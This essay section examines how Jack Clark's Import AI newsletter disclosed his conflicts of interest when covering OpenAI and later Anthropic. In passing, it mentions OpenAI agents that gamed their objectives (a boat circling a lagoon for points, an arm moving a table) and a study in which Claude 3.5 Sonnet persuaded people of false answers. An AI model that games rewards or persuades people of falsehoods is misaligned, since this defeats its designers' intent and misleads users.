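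Later language models mostly learned in the order Shah had suggested, first from human text and then by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that practised on problems with checkable answers, using a relative of PPO that keeps the clipped ratio. The model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It is still difficult to say how much of the wider progress came from computing power and how much from algorithms, partly because the two interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) studied gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gains it could explain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind current language models. The benefit of that change grew with the amount of computation, so it helped laboratories with large computers the most.

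## How the newsletter handled its author's conflict of interest

Clark had a conflict of interest whenever *Import AI* covered OpenAI, because readers relied on his judgement of the company's results while the company paid his salary. His job there included explaining AI to journalists and regulators. The conflict doesn't mean that he judged the results badly.

### Clark's job at OpenAI

Clark told readers about his job at OpenAI in August 2016, in an item headed "OpenAI imports Jack". In issue 4 he wrote that being Strategy and Communications Director basically meant "explaining AI to the world", including journalists, researchers and regulators. He added, "I shall continue to write this newsletter in my spare time." The disclosure was clear, but the newsletter was only a few weeks old, so most people who read its coverage of OpenAI Five in 2018 had presumably never seen the disclosure.

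He still had the same title on 18 April 2018, when he gave *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) to a House subcommittee. By 14 February 2019 he was policy director, according to *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, The Next Web's report on the launch of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. He could have had either title when he wrote the Dota 2 notices of July and August 2018, but both jobs involved speaking for OpenAI.

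On the day of the GPT-2 launch, Clark described his work in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up*, an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said he spent perhaps half his time talking to policymakers and others about AI in general as well as OpenAI's own ideas. He again called the newsletter spare-time work, but he also recommended that people interested in AI policy start newsletters, because political staff kept telling him they needed more to read and because writing one lets you "make friends with the very people you may want to work with".

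The newsletter was useful to Clark's job even if he wrote it at weekends. A U.S. House of Representatives biography of him from April 2018 lists it among his credentials, alongside his talks on AI policy and his place on a national security task force. Journalists sometimes tried to separate the two roles. One press report excerpted on his website quotes him about a paper he had first flagged in the newsletter, and describes him as OpenAI's policy director "speaking in a personal capacity".

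His financial interest in 2018 was probably just his salary, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit. He may have received equity later, which a journalist who knew him described in Entrepreneur as possible but uncertain.

### What readers could see

The main disclosure in issues 101 to 110 was the section for OpenAI's news, which appeared in six of the ten. Clark usually wrote "we" and "our" there, so anyone who read it would have guessed that he worked for the company, but he never mentioned his job in any of the ten issues. This omission matters because an engineer who passes on a colleague's result has a milder conflict than someone who handles the company's communications.

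Clark was not consistent about the separate section or the use of "we". Issue 103 combined OpenAI's news with the newsletter's own, listing OpenAI's image generator, Glow, alongside press coverage of Clark's comments on a Facebook system. In the same issue, he wrote "we" about the Dota project in an ordinary item on software bugs.

Clark mentioned OpenAI's work in other research items without indicating his connection to it. In issue 101 he wrote that recent experiments had repopularised evolution strategies, a method that improves a system by trying random variations and favouring the ones that work. He linked to OpenAI's blog but did not say that the experiments were his employer's. In issue 104 he wrote in the third person about OpenAI Gym, a set of standard test environments, crediting it with helping to standardise reinforcement learning research.

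Clark was more explicit in *Import AI #99*, though only in passing. The issue covered an article by Will Hurd, a Republican congressman who wanted the federal government to use more AI. Clark added a link to a hearing at which he himself had "testified on behalf of OpenAI and the AI Index", the latter a Stanford project that measures progress in AI. In doing so, he also disclosed a connection to Hurd, who had chaired the subcommittee that heard his testimony in April.

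Clark could be much more direct about smaller interests. In issue 108 he recommended a comic talk on computer security by James Mickens, an adviser on a programme that Clark had attended at Harvard and MIT. Beneath it he put a "Bias alert", explaining that they had met a couple of times and that he had once made a cardboard pyramid, covered it in glitter and emailed Mickens a photograph of it. His other interests received a mixture of treatments:

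| Issue | What Clark published | How he marked his interest |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Conference notice with an Import AI discount code | No label |
| 105 | Conference notice with the same code | "Sponsored" |
| 108 | Recommendation of a talk by an acquaintance | "Bias alert" and an explanation |
| 109 | Job notice for the AI Index | Said that he sat on its steering committee |
| 101 to 105, 109 | News from OpenAI | Separate section, usually "we" |
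| 101, 104 | OpenAI's work within research items | Nothing |

Clark may have thought that the section's name made a bias alert about OpenAI unnecessary. Many readers also knew that he worked there. In *对话OpenAI Jack Clark*, a transcript of a podcast from early 2018 published by the Chinese news site 机器之心, the host introduces him first as the newsletter's author and then as someone who worked on policy and communications for OpenAI. Still, the table suggests that he decided case by case whether to include an alert.

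The emails may also have carried a standing notice about the conflict of interest. The archived versions of issues 101 to 110 can't settle this because they have no header or footer, and the biography on the website's about page now names Anthropic. Neither these issues nor the current about page contains a written policy on covering OpenAI, so readers can only infer Clark's policy from his practice.

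### Restraint and missing scrutiny

Clark may have kept the notices short out of restraint, putting OpenAI's news in a separate section and declining to praise it. The notices could also be company announcements that he didn't question the way he questioned other laboratories. There is good evidence for both readings, because a writer can withhold praise and criticism at the same time.

The Dota coverage did little to promote OpenAI. Clark put "loses twice" in a heading but did not report the Benchmark win in the archived issues, and he left out the consolation in OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* (2018) that losing "shows the amazing skill of top professionals". In issue 102 he gave DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents more space and more admiration than he gave OpenAI Five in any item. His item in issue 108 on warehouse robots trained with PPO did not mention that OpenAI had invented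 the algorithm.

He was similarly restrained in front of Congress. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee that by 2018 AI systems could "compete with humans" at StarCraft II and Dota 2. He testified in June 2019, ten weeks after OpenAI Five beat OG, but did not mention that win. He used two of OpenAI's own systems as examples of AI going wrong. One, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and catching fire instead of finishing the race. The other, a simulated robot arm, moved a table instead of sliding a puck across it.

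This kind of candour can also be good public relations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clark compared OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 to a manufacturer telling the press that its new lawn mower leaks a little oil. He hypothesised that journalists thought companies' flaws got too little coverage, so being open about one might lead to a better discussion. The "loses twice" heading might have helped OpenAI in the same way, by making the newsletter look trustworthy. There is no evidence that Clark had this in mind in August 2018, and readers were better off with an accurate heading in any case.

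Clark was not always restrained in his praise. In issue 99 he called a new OpenAI language model "interesting" because it had learned from large amounts of text and then scored well on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The model was the first GPT, so his interest was justified. But he added no caveats, though earlier in the issue he had been "a little skeptical" of a comparison in another group's paper. That paper compared its method with an older algorithm when newer ones already did better on the same Atari games.

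The case that Clark scrutinized OpenAI less than other companies is fairly strong. When Google and DeepMind built a lip-reading system that outperformed professionals, he objected that their paper ignored the obvious use in surveillance. When Microsoft called for government regulation of facial recognition, he offered a "don't get too excited" interpretation, pointing out that a large company can afford to comply with rules that might be hard on a startup. But in the Dota notices he never asked what OpenAI gained from playing public matches, though publicity is an obvious answer.

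The 2018 Dota items also had no "Why it matters" assessment, and the item on OpenAI Five's two losses was mostly OpenAI's own text. The only outside view was a link to Mike Cook's interview.

Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out that OpenAI Five could play only 18 of Dota's heroes, which would have taken one sentence. Directly below the notice about the two losses, Clark described another OpenAI project, on training agents to seek out things they could not predict. In one short paragraph, he explained that these curious agents beat agents acting at random on most of a set of Atari games, but could get stuck in front of a television because the changing static was always new. He also linked to an article in Quartz.

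The difference may be that OpenAI discussed the weakness of its curiosity research in the paper, but did not mention the number of heroes in its post on The International. Clark seems to have passed on OpenAI's caveats without adding many of his own. An exception is issue 102, where he worried about the military flavour of game-playing research, explicitly including OpenAI's. Even there, he criticised where the research might lead and did not question the results.

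Clark's omissions did not consistently favour his employer, since he left out wins as well as restrictions. But the missing scrutiny probably mattered more than the missing praise to readers trying to understand OpenAI Five. Clark was unusually well placed to explain what the matches showed, and he mostly left that to the company's blog.

An independent digest from the same weeks shows how much of this came from the conflict and how much from the format. *Skynet This Week #7* (Kurenkov and Aryabumi, 2018), which covered AI news from 13 to 27 August, put "OpenAI's big loss" first in both its title and its list of items, while Clark's notice came near the end of his issue. It linked to a report in The Register, Clark's former employer, instead of OpenAI's account. But its single sentence on the loss mentioned a match against a top-20 professional team without giving the score or restrictions.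 Clark's notice was more informative because it reported both losses and listed three changes since the Benchmark match.

The previous edition, *Skynet This Week #6* (Kurenkov and Constantino, 2018), covered the Benchmark win, linking to a report in The Verge and calling OpenAI's progress "impressive". The digest therefore covered both the win and the loss, each time with a link to an outside journalist's report, while *Import AI* covered only the loss and used OpenAI as its source. The digest chose better sources, but it did not examine what the games had tested any more closely than Clark did.

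### The same problem at Anthropic

Clark left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, where he is now Head of Public Benefit, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. His conflict of interest is probably larger now than it was at OpenAI, because a co-founder usually owns part of the company. Anthropic also competes directly with many of the laboratories he writes about.

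Clark discloses this on the newsletter's current about page, where he says he co-founded Anthropic, "an AI safety and research company", and was previously policy director of OpenAI, "an AI deployment company". These descriptions are slightly slanted, since Anthropic also deploys AI and OpenAI also does research. He does not say there how he covers either company.

The openings of individual issues are less direct. In the welcome notes to *Import AI 410* and *Import AI 414* (2025) and *Import AI 457* and *Import AI 467* (2026), Clark jokes about the coffee that keeps the newsletter going and asks readers to subscribe, but does not mention Anthropic. Issue 410 then begins with his essay on AI policy, and issue 467 lists the pacing of AI progress among its subjects. Both topics bear on Anthropic's business.

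The first item in issue 414 is a closer parallel to the Dota notices. It covers a study in which AI models, "in particular Claude 3.5 Sonnet", were better than people at persuading others of both true and false answers. In the item's opening paragraph, Clark doesn't identify Claude as Anthropic's model or mention his connection to the company. A short note beside the model's name would have informed email readers, who may never open the about page.
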